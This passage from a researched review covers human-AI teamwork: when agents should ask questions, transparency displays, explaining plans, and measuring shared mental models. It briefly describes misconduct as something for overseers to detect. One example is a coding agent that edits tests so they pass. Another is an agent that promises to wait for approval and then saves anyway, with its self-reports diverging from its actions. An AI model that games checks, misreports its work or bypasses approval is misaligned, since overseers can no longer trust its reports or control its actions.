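Agents with these limits kept 86 to 94 percent of the unlimited score, but agents that couldn't ask anything already earned much of that score, so the last column is a better guide to the limits' effect. It shows that allowing a single question kept about half of the gain from unlimited questions, and that later questions added less and less. The researchers calculate that a limit of three is worthwhile for a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost.

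Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16 percent, so a firm limit on questions is more reliable. The best limit depends on the model. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

A limit doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. In another version, the agent checked each question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the cost by a further 13 percent with little loss of reward. Without the record, the check removed good questions as readily as bad ones. An agent can also ask needless questions and still miss useful ones. In the shopping tasks, users held back about seven requirements each, and agents with no limit discovered only 31 percent of them.

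Asking too many questions can harm an agent's work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing the agent a moderate number of questions raised its success rate on airline and retail tasks from about 15 percent to over 21 percent. Allowing more than that hurt performance, apparently because the extra information distracted the agent.

Researchers who combine accuracy and questions into one score have to decide how many mistakes a question is worth. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that helps a simulated person at home over several days, and divided its accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. By this measure, a robot that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6, the same as one that is right 90 percent of the time but asks at every second step. That trade-off may be reasonable for fetching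 a cup, but a charity would surely accept a few more questions to avoid writing to the wrong people. He and colleagues acknowledge that the score also weights every question equally.

Training can help agents ask fewer and better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. After training, the model recovered 78 percent of the removed details, up from 28 percent. It did no better than before when it couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from questioning rather than better guessing.

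In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the trained and untrained versions to recreate a picture they could see. They answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained version and 4.9 with the untrained one, and took 440 seconds per picture instead of 534. Their answers also increased the final image's similarity to the target by an average of 0.0160 with the trained version and 0.0085 with the untrained one. Both gains were small, as the maximum similarity was 1.

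The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, so people read and wrote more in total (267 words versus 195). The task also suits this kind of training unusually well because participants could find the answer by looking at the picture, whereas a manager who hasn't thought about online donors can't look up her own preference.

### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents work for the same person, each question can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact. In each period, it can either search the records for that fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, even while a question is waiting for an answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and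 answers.

An agent doesn't know whether the records contain its missing fact. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and α the chance that a single search finds the fact if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

The numerator is the chance that the fact is in the records, the first *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first *k* searches all fail, whether or not the fact is there. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure, the chance is 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21. It falls to 0.14 after two failures and 0.08 after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

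An agent with no other work should therefore search until it has failed a certain number of times, and then ask. The number depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person. In one example that Wang and colleagues work out with these probabilities, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay. It should ask after one failed search if an interruption is as bad as three periods of delay, and after three failed searches if it is as bad as eight. The agent can keep searching while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

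Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, even though it may make the question seem less urgent. Suppose a search takes 10 minutes and has a 50 percent chance of answering the question, and the manager also needs 10 minutes to reply. If the agent has nothing else to do, asking at once finishes the job in 10 minutes. Searching first takes 10 minutes if it works and 20 if it doesn't, so it takes five minutes longer on average, but it has an even chance of sparing the manager the question.

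Suppose the agent also has 10 minutes of other work. If it asks at once, it can do that work while she replies and still finish in 10 minutes. If it searches first, it finishes in 20 minutes whether or not the search succeeds. Searching first has the same chance of sparing her a question, but it now delays the finish by 10 minutes, so the agent has more reason to ask.

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each question's urgency and the chance that a search will answer it always gives the best order for a person to answer several waiting questions. In their example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and the records have a 75 percent chance of containing its answer. Task B is less urgent, with a 10 percent chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. The table shows the lowest total cost after each first choice.

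| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only the agents on tasks A and B are waiting for answers, the person should answer A first. If the agent on task C is also waiting, the person should start with B, even though nothing about A or B has changed. While the person answers B, the agent on task A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to answer C. A fixed score for each task therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

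The exact solution takes too long to compute for many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the pairwise coordination policy. It first calculates the penalty for each task as if no other task needed the person. It then calculates how much sharing the person would add to the penalty for each pair of tasks. For example, if two agents can do nothing without an answer and the person is available half the time, the agent that goes second waits two extra periods on average. If each period of its delay carries a penalty of 1, the pair's extra penalty is 2. The policy estimates the future penalty of any situation by adding up the separate and extra penalties. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future penalties.

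The researchers tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07 percent above the optimum on average and 1.87 percent above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18 percent lower than always asking in order of urgency, 29 percent lower than searching once and then asking, and 31 percent lower than asking in random order.

Most of these savings come from weighing searching against asking for each task separately. A policy that did this and ignored the other tasks was only 1.2 percent above the optimum. The pairwise calculation matters more as the number of tasks grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12 percent compared with the policy that ignored sharing. Someone running three or four agents would therefore get most of the benefit if each agent chose sensibly between searching and asking.

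Wang and colleagues also had agents based on gpt-6.1-sol choose suppliers under each policy, with a scripted person answering questions. The pairwise policy had or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, its average cost was 11 percent lower than that of the policy that ignored sharing, but results varied widely across the ten groups of tasks in that setting.

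The model assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct, and that a central controller has the correct probabilities of finding each fact and of reaching the person. With wrong estimates of these probabilities, the policy did only slightly worse on average, but in the worst case it did 10 percent worse than the optimum. The model also treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas real people tend to sit down and answer several questions at once. Most importantly, agents in the model never guess. A real agent can merge the two sheets on a reasonable assumption and undo the merge later, which is often the best choice when a mistake is easy to reverse.

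### What people check after answering questions

People may check an agent's result less carefully after they have answered a good question from it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this by planting mistakes in an assistant's recommendations. Each of 180 people worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and a preference that the request left open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the three preferences before it answered, and gave the rest an answer straight away.

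Each participant received one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement. For example, a participant needed a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant asked whether they would fit it themselves. If they said yes, the faulty recommendation was a lock that they could fit themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The participant could spot the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the requirements listed on the screen.

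| Measure | No questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reading and accepted more recommendations of both kinds. They also named fewer of the mistakes and later said they had noticed fewer (40 percent against 50 percent), but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that answering questions made people more willing to accept faulty advice, but not whether it made them worse at spotting the faults.

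The clearest effect on what people caught was that those who had answered questions missed more mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about than in the rest. Among them, 23 percent named a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 37 percent for a mistake elsewhere. They accepted 60 percent of recommendations with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about and 43 percent of those with a mistake elsewhere. The 43 percent is close to the 39 percent accepted by the group without questions, so most of the extra acceptance was for mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about.

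Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that they and the assistant have already settled what they discussed, as they would after a similar exchange with a person. Or they may read a recommendation less critically when it follows their stated preference. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the assistant always followed the answers it received. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but did not report more trust in the assistant.

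The questions also led people to accept more of the correct recommendations and ask for fewer changes to suit their preferences. However, participants didn't have to live with the result, and they might have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money. The mistakes were also all broken requirements, which the researchers chose because only one of 21 people in a pilot study spotted a factual error.

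Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent should check its work most carefully in the parts it has asked about, and show which requirements it has checked. If the manager tells the agent to send one letter per person, she may see that it has merged the two sheets and check nothing else. But the agent could follow that instruction and still break her earlier rule that every column must match, so it should check the merged rows against that rule before showing them to her.

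## Showing what the agent is doing and why

The manager can check the merged rows only if she can see them and knows which rule the agent applied. The agent's full log would be too long to be useful, since a job on a few thousand donors may produce thousands of lines, so someone has to decide what the agent shows, in how much detail and where on the screen.

### Observing, predicting and directing

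*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a design method for robots that work with people. The method starts from the ways partners depend on each other and sets three requirements. Observability means each partner can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each behaves consistently enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

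All three apply in both directions. The manager should be able to see which rows the agent has marked, count on it to wait for her approval, and stop it. The agent should be able to see that Daniel has the file open, know roughly when he will finish, and ask him to leave a column alone until the agent has saved its work.

Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study in which a team of scientists could not watch their robot carry out commands in the desert, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also did not know why the robot made some of its decisions, and they had no authority over actions that only it could perform.

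To work out what a display needs, the designer lists each step of the job, the abilities it requires, who could do it and who could help. Some help is essential, as when a robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a person confirms that an object is a coffee mug because the robot sometimes misidentifies mugs. To give that help, the person needs to see the robot's camera image, know when the robot will ask, and have a way to answer before it picks up the wrong object.

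The screen can leave out information that supports no dependency between the human and the agent. Johnson and colleagues recommend only as much observability, predictability and directability as the job needs, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They applied their method in a virtual robotics competition with 26 teams from eight countries. But a competition compares whole systems, so we can't tell from the results how much these three requirements contributed.

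### Three levels of detail

A designer who accepts these requirements still has to choose which parts of the agent's status to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts them into three levels adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table gives an example message from the charity's agent for each level.

| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
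|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed actions | "I'm looking for identical rows in the donor list. I've checked 3,000 of 4,000 and marked 46 for removal." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "I left 12 similar pairs unmarked because the first names differ, and you said every column must match." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "I should finish by 11 on Thursday. Between 4 and 8 of those pairs are probably one person entered twice." |

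In Endsley's theory each level depends on the one before, but a person may not need all three levels of information from an agent. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Reasons are most useful when the agent rejects an option that looks obviously right. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for several uncrewed vehicles, each shown as an icon. A larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance that the agent passed over the closest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment.

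Forecasts are harder to present. Chen and colleagues found no consensus in the research they reviewed on the best way to show uncertainty, but the research suggested that people find numerical probabilities confusing and do better with ranges or graphics.

Transparency should lower people's trust in an agent when it reveals that the agent is unreliable. Chen and colleagues want people to accept the agent's correct suggestions and reject its incorrect ones. Asking participants only how much they trust the agent therefore can't show whether a display works.

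### When reasons helped and when more detail hurt

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues counted how often people accepted an agent's bad advice. Each of 60 participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the current route, and a commander reported by message whether each hazard was real or had cleared. Over three half-hour missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong.

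The participants were split into three equal groups. The first saw only the agent's suggestions, the second also saw its reasons, and the third saw the suggestions, the reasons, and how many hours earlier the agent had received its information.

| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Average time taken to accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 8.0 seconds |
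| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 6.1 seconds |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 7.9 seconds |

Without reasons, people accepted just over half of the wrong suggestions. With reasons, they accepted about a fifth, probably because they could compare the stated hazard with the commander's latest message. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

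Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit, which suggests that more disclosure isn't always safer. A careful supervisor would want to know how old a report is, but age alone doesn't settle whether a four-hour-old report of fog is still true. Wright and colleagues conclude that ambiguous information encouraged people to go along with the agent. The agent might help more by drawing the conclusion for them, for example by saying that the fog report is four hours old and that the commander has since reported clear weather.

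Overall, the three groups took about equally long to respond to wrong suggestions. People who saw reasons and still accepted a wrong suggestion did so faster than people who saw no reasons. A plausible reason may have made some of them think less, but only 11 people who saw reasons accepted any wrong suggestions.

In a second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the alternative route as well as the current one. With this map, the agent's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice, and individual differences mattered more. Adding the age of the information again appeared to make people decide faster and perform worse. An agent's reasons therefore seem most valuable when people can't see the relevant facts for themselves.

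Forecasts helped more in a planning task. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent that recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not.

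*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this and other early experiments. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, and transparency did not seem to affect workload or response time. In the only experiment that measured situation awareness, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved it, but not when the agent also showed its uncertainty. Showing uncertainty raised usability ratings in one experiment and lowered them in another. The evidence therefore supports showing reasons more strongly than it supports always showing uncertainty.

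Most of these experiments involved researchers from the group that proposed the three levels. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues acknowledge another limitation in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (2019), which is that each decision was separate from the ones before. In real work, one decision changes the next. Barnes and colleagues imagine a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge, just as the task becomes more urgent. The person can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then look at its new plan, or suggest sending an aircraft and ask the agent to work out the consequences. Both approaches require a display that keeps up with events and lets the person respond.

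The right amount of detail also depends on how much time the person has. Someone choosing between plans can study a comparison of the plans' likely outcomes. A soldier whose squad includes a small robot needs a few icons that show the robot's status at a glance. In a driverless car, a display that urges immediate action may make the passenger grab the wheel when they shouldn't, so Barnes and colleagues recommend using the display to warn of traffic and pedestrians further ahead.

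### Displays for a whole team

When several people direct agents, each person also needs to know what the others' agents are doing. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied teams of three people who each controlled three simulated vehicles. New contacts appeared on a map, and the team had to identify each one and then send aid or neutralise a threat.

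In the first experiment, with ten teams, each person controlled either one type of vehicle or one vehicle of every type. The teams with mixed vehicles coped better when contacts arrived unevenly, but they were slower overall. They sent more than one vehicle to the same contact an average of 16.7 times per session, compared with 9.8 in the specialised teams. Meanwhile, other contacts waited even though some vehicles were idle.

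The second experiment tested whether better displays could solve this problem for teams with mixed vehicles. Its 72 participants used four versions of the screen. The first had no additional display. The second shrank a contact's icon and turned it white once someone had assigned a vehicle to it. The third listed the contacts that nobody had claimed, and the fourth had both features.

| Display | Average time to deal with a contact | Chat messages | Workload, out of 100 |
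|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 292 seconds | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| White icons | 277 seconds | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List | 262 seconds | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 seconds | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both displays, teams were 17 percent faster and sent fewer than half as many messages, mostly because people no longer had to report what they were doing. Workload fell only slightly.

The icons and the list showed the same information, but people used them differently. White icons reduced duplicated work, while the list alone did little to prevent it. Someone about to send a vehicle looks at the contact on the map, so they need to see there that a teammate has claimed it. Participants found the list more useful for noticing new contacts and ones that everyone had forgotten. However, the white icons made it harder to tell what type a contact was, and the list covered part of the map. Teams kept the list hidden for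 a fifth of the time.

These displays showed only who had claimed what, which is first-level information, and the vehicles made few decisions that needed explaining. The experiment is good evidence for showing assignments, but it is not evidence for or against showing teammates an agent's reasons.

Showing everyone everything is probably a mistake. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a simplified shared display improved a team's performance, while complete copies of teammates' screens worsened it and increased workload. The National Academies report recommends displays suited to each person's role, with filters for calling up information about teammates when needed. For the donor list, Daniel needs to see which rows the agent is about to change, and the manager needs to see which donors it proposes to remove. Neither needs the agent's similarity score for every pair of names.

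### Explaining only the difference that matters

A display that suits someone's role may still tell them things they already know. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, a way to choose an explanation for a particular person. The agent compares its own model of the situation with its estimate of the person's model, then looks for the fewest corrections to the person's model that would make the agent's plan look like the best one.

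More exactly, let *P* be the agent's estimate of the person's model, and let *E* be a set of corrections taken from the agent's own model. The agent looks for the smallest *E* for which

cost of the agent's plan in *P* + *E* = lowest cost of any plan in *P* + *E*.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel across a building, and the cost of a plan is the distance it travels.

| Route | Length | What the robot knows | What it thinks the person believes |
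|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 40 metres | Pallets block it | Open |
| Workshop | 70 metres | Locked | Open |
| Courtyard | 100 metres | Open | Open |

The robot sets off through the courtyard. To the person, this looks like a mistake, because they believe a route less than half as long is open. The smallest sufficient explanation is that pallets are blocking the corridor and the workshop is locked. If the robot mentioned only the pallets, the person would expect it to go through the workshop, which they think is open. Mentioning the pallets would be enough if the person already knew the workshop was locked. The person may also be wrong about the robot's battery level, but the robot can leave that out because it doesn't affect the choice of route.

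A minimal explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Suppose an 80-metre route also runs through the loading bay. The person believes the bay is shut, but it is open and the robot is too wide for the door. If the person later finds the bay open, the courtyard route will look wrong again. Chakraborti's group also defined a longer kind of explanation that would still hold after any further correction from the robot's model. In this example, it would include the width of the door.

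Model reconciliation can fail when the agent misjudges what the person believes. If the robot tells the person about the pallets when they already know, it wastes a few words. But if it wrongly assumes that they know, it mentions only the workshop, and they may order it back towards the blocked corridor. When the agent is unsure whether someone knows a fact that affects the plan, it should usually include that fact in its explanation.

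People can't yet rely on language-model agents to estimate what a person believes, because untrained models predicted the guides' views poorly in the 2026 map-drawing study. It is easier to let the person ask a question such as "Why not take the corridor?", which shows their beliefs.

The method also assumes the agent's model is correct. If the pallets have moved since the robot last looked, its explanation will persuade the person of something false. The robot should therefore give its evidence, for instance that its camera saw the pallets ten minutes ago, so that someone in the corridor can correct it.

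### Reading an agent's plans and traces

A language-model agent often leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of its messages, its commands and their results. A programmer can open a coding agent's trace and see nearly everything it did. But observability in coactive design also requires that people can interpret what they see, and a long trace is hard to interpret.

People review even plans selectively, though plans are much shorter. Most people who trusted the flawed plan for two currency exchanges had the faulty step in front of them.

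This favours a short summary that puts the agent's choices first and links each one to the relevant part of the trace. The links matter because the summary may be wrong. "All tests pass" gives a programmer little to check. It would be more useful to say that the agent ran 212 tests, changed two of them because they expected the old behaviour, and did not try the new code on the live database. The programmer could then open the two changed tests and judge whether the agent had fixed the program or only made the tests easier to pass.

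Model reconciliation suggests that the agent should also explain where its understanding of the task differs from the programmer's. Suppose the programmer asks for a change to a settings file, and the agent edits a different file because the program no longer reads the first one. The trace may contain 40 searches that led to this discovery, but the programmer needs only one sentence about it, next to the edit that would otherwise look like a mistake.

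## Measuring how far the two models match

An agent can explain a difference in understanding only if someone has found it. To look for one, researchers can pause the work and question both partners, compare how each relates the main concepts, ask each to predict the other, or search their messages for conflicting beliefs. They can also try to infer the partners' beliefs from their actions alone.

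Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so every method infers it from what someone says or does. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, most researchers think it is best to measure the expectations a model produces, since expectations are what help a team coordinate. Other methods include interviews, drawings and "teach-back", in which a person explains the system to someone else. Sanchez and colleagues warn that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is.

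### Pausing the work to ask questions

The best-tested instrument is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays, and ask each participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare the answers with the simulator's records or with the judgement of an expert who has full information about the situation. For the donor list, they might ask whether Daniel is editing the file, whether his edits affect the matching and whether the agent will finish on time.

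*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. One review covered 152 studies in which theory predicted a difference in awareness, for instance between novices and experts. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 percent of them, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM, an alternative in which people answer questions one at a time while they continue working, had a detection rate of 64 percent. They can look at their displays and put off a question until they are less busy, so their scores partly reflect their workload.

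Pausing may also disturb people less than questioning them as they work. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT worsened performance or workload, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM did, although some reviews call SAGAT intrusive. These results show that SAGAT can distinguish between groups or displays. There is little good evidence on how consistent its scores are, so we can be less confident in a single person's score.

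Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but much less informative. In most studies that Moens and colleagues cover, self-ratings did not correlate significantly with SAGAT scores. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded may rate their awareness too highly. It is therefore better to ask a person which rows the agent will remove than whether they understand what it is doing.

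A language-model agent can also answer SAGAT questions, and pausing it causes little disruption. A researcher can copy its context at the pause, question the copy and let the original continue, so the questions don't influence the work. The copy should have no access to tools, or it may look up the answers.

A researcher can hide information from a pilot by switching off a display, but can't hide an agent's context from it. If the context includes the time of Daniel's last edit, the agent can look it up when asked, even if it didn't consider that edit when planning the merge. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent had the information, but not that its actions depend on it.

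To test that, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the actions change. Suppose the manager has told the agent to show her the rows before it saves. The researcher runs the agent 20 times from the same point with this instruction and 20 times without it. If the agent stops for approval 19 times with the instruction and 18 times without it, something else is probably making it stop, even if it can repeat the rule accurately. The researcher needs several runs because the same agent may act differently each time.

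### Scoring agreement and accuracy separately

Suppose a researcher pauses the donor job and asks the manager and the agent ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether Daniel has the file open. The table shows how many questions fall into each combination of right and wrong answers.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager right** | 5 | 1 |
| **Manager wrong** | 1 | 3 |

They agree on eight questions (5 + 3), but each is right on only six (5 + 1). If they compare answers, they will notice the two disagreements. Even if they settle both correctly, they will then agree on all ten questions and still be wrong about three. Only a check against the file or another outside source can reveal those three mistakes.

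Yes-or-no questions make agreement look higher than it is, because two wrong answers always match. Two partners who guessed at random would agree on about half of them. If the researcher asked instead how many people were editing the file, the manager and the agent could both be wrong and still disagree.

A simple count also gives every question equal weight for both partners. The National Academies report distinguishes shared situation awareness, which is the same understanding of what several members need to know, from team situation awareness, which is each member having the understanding their own responsibilities require. The manager and the agent both need to know whether the matching rule has changed, but only the agent needs to know which column holds the postcode, so the manager's ignorance of it shouldn't lower the score.

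Andrews and colleagues describe other scores from Nancy Cooke's group that account for specialisation. Researchers can test people only on their own role, test them on their teammates' roles, or count the facts that at least one member knows. In the example, at least one partner is right on seven questions. Cooke's group found that members often learned more about each other's roles over time, and that teams performed better as members learned more.

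### Comparing how the partners relate concepts

SAGAT questions are mostly about the present moment. To measure more lasting knowledge, researchers often ask people how strongly pairs of concepts are related, as they did in the flight-combat simulation and the study of Singapore combat teams.

Suppose the manager and the agent rate how strongly each pair of these five concepts is related: "duplicate", "identical row", "same address", "approval" and "saving the file". The researcher keeps only the pairs that each partner rates as strongly related.

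| Strongly related pair | Manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate and identical row | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate and approval | Yes | No |
| Approval and saving the file | Yes | No |
| Duplicate and same address | No | Yes |
| Duplicate and saving the file | No | Yes |

They share one of the five links, or 20 percent. The pattern is more useful than the percentage because it suggests that the agent treats a shared address as a sign of a duplicate and doesn't expect to need approval before saving.

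The researcher chooses the concepts, so the method can miss whatever nobody thought to include. If "online donors" isn't on the list, the method can't reveal a disagreement about the second sheet. It is also slow for longer lists, since five concepts make 10 pairs but 20 make 190.

A language-model agent can fill in a rating scale and take part in an interview, which Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an AI system could not easily do. However, its ratings may reflect how people generally use the words, not how it will do this job. For example, it could rate "approval" and "saving the file" as closely related because they often are in offices, then save the file without asking for approval. Repeating the ratings with different wording would test whether they are stable, but not whether the agent acts on them.

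### Predicting the partner's next action

Prediction is a more direct test, because a shared mental model is mainly meant to help partners anticipate each other. The manager predicts whether the agent will merge two similar rows, and the agent predicts what Daniel will work on when he returns to the file. The researcher then compares each prediction with what happens, without needing an expert to supply the right answers.

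The choice of cases affects the score. If the agent merges only 2 of every 100 pairs of similar records, someone who always predicts that it won't merge them will be right 98 percent of the time and miss both merges. A better test would include several pairs on which the manager and the agent might differ, such as the records of a mother and daughter at one address.

A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. The manager may expect the agent to keep two rows separate because the first names differ, when it does so because one row has no postcode. Adding the postcode and asking her to predict again would expose the mistake.

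This method can test the manager's model of the agent without relying on what the agent says about itself. A researcher can also ask the agent to predict its next action and compare the prediction with what several copies of it do. If the predictions are often wrong, the agent's account of its plans is a poor guide to its behaviour. The reasons it gives for its actions may be wrong even when its predictions are right.

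Testing the agent's model of a person takes an extra step, because the agent may not act on a correct prediction. It may correctly predict that Daniel will start editing a file at 2:00 and still overwrite the file at 2:05. The researcher can tell some copies of the agent that Daniel has gone home and see whether they schedule the work differently from the copies that weren't told. If they don't, the prediction isn't influencing how the agent schedules the work.

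### Coding the partners' messages

Partners reveal some of their beliefs as they work, so researchers can also look for differences in what the partners say. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) calls these differences discrepancies and sorts them into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | One partner's model lacks something that another partner believes | Daniel has split the address column, but the agent's model doesn't include the change. |
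| Belief contradiction | One partner believes something and another believes the opposite | The manager thinks the agent needs approval to save, and the agent thinks it doesn't. |
| False belief | The established facts contradict what a partner believes | The agent thinks nobody has edited the file since the morning, but the file's history shows an edit at noon. |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts what a partner believes | The agent thinks two donors are married, and no record says whether they are. |

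A researcher needs a reliable record of the facts to identify a false belief. Without one, the researcher can still find contradictions, omissions and unsupported beliefs.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied these categories to 20 pairs of people who played four eight-minute levels of a video game. Both players stood on the same tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far. The photographer had powerful binoculars but needed the spotter to describe the targets. A language model transcribed their speech, and people corrected the transcripts. Another language model then tracked each player's beliefs, goals and commitments and identified the discrepancies.

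It found 1,447, or about 18 per pair in each level. Each pair's total ranged from 44 to 176. Omissions were the most common type and followed the most consistent pattern. Contradictions varied more, and many pairs had far fewer of them by the last level. False and unsupported beliefs were rare.

The task probably explains some of the omissions, since each player started with information the other lacked. Many omissions may have been harmless, because the photographer didn't need to know everything in the spotter's instructions. A high count therefore doesn't necessarily mean the partners were about to make a mistake.

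Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used the average number of discrepancies in a pair's first three levels to predict the number in the fourth. Across the 20 pairs, the predicted and actual numbers correlated at 0.56. The researchers acknowledge that stable differences between pairs could produce this correlation even if early misunderstandings had no effect on later ones. For example, a pair that always leaves a lot unsaid will have a high count on every level.

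The correlation also doesn't measure how well the pairs played. The researchers compared discrepancies with task scores for only two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 points, and the other scored 8. That fits the theory, but two pairs are too few to establish a relationship.

### How well language models track beliefs

The accuracy of the 1,447 count depends on the language model that produced it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had tested three such models on a similar task. They used six recorded conversations, containing 1,142 utterances, in which a director with a partly incorrect map guided a searcher through a building.

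Two people and three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma) read the transcripts and, after each utterance, recorded any change in what the speakers believed, wanted and had committed to do. A pair of people made a reference record by doing the same exercise with video from the searcher's head camera. A language model then compared each transcript-only record with the reference. The table shows the total number of discrepancies the language model reported over the six conversations.

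| Who made the record | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 |

The models often added beliefs or goals that the reference did not support. In one case, the director hesitated, saying "uh" while describing a room, and o3-mini recorded a goal the director had not expressed. Errors clustered in utterances that referred to locations or contained hesitations. The people added fewer unsupported beliefs, but they also made many errors, because a transcript leaves out much of what the searcher can see.

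The table can't show whether people or models did better overall, because each model judged its own record and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, they found that 88 percent of the discrepancies reported for o3-mini were correct, compared with 79 percent for Gemma and 73 percent for Claude. Only 52 percent of those reported for the people were correct, so Claude may have greatly overstated the people's errors.

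Newer models should handle hesitations and directions better, but no model can reliably recover what neither partner said. When one partner is an AI agent, the researcher can fill some of these gaps with the agent's log and the history of the files it uses. The researcher can also use the log to check the agent's own messages. If the agent writes "I'll wait for your approval" and then saves the file, the action is better evidence of its working model than the message.

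*Communication to Completion* (2025) proposes the Alignment Factor, a score for teams of language-model agents that changes as the agents exchange messages. In its framework, a higher score makes the agents work more efficiently. Because this benefit appears to be built in, a faster team would not be independent evidence that alignment helps. A single score also doesn't show which belief needs correcting.

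### Inferring beliefs from actions

Partners may be too busy to answer questions or explain themselves. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a way for a computer to detect a mismatch between people's mental models from what they do. In one of the paper's simulations of heart surgery, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse to fetch an item. Sutures are in a cabinet in the operating room, and scalpels are in a storage area next door. The computer can tell that the scrub nurse has made a request, but not which item it was for.

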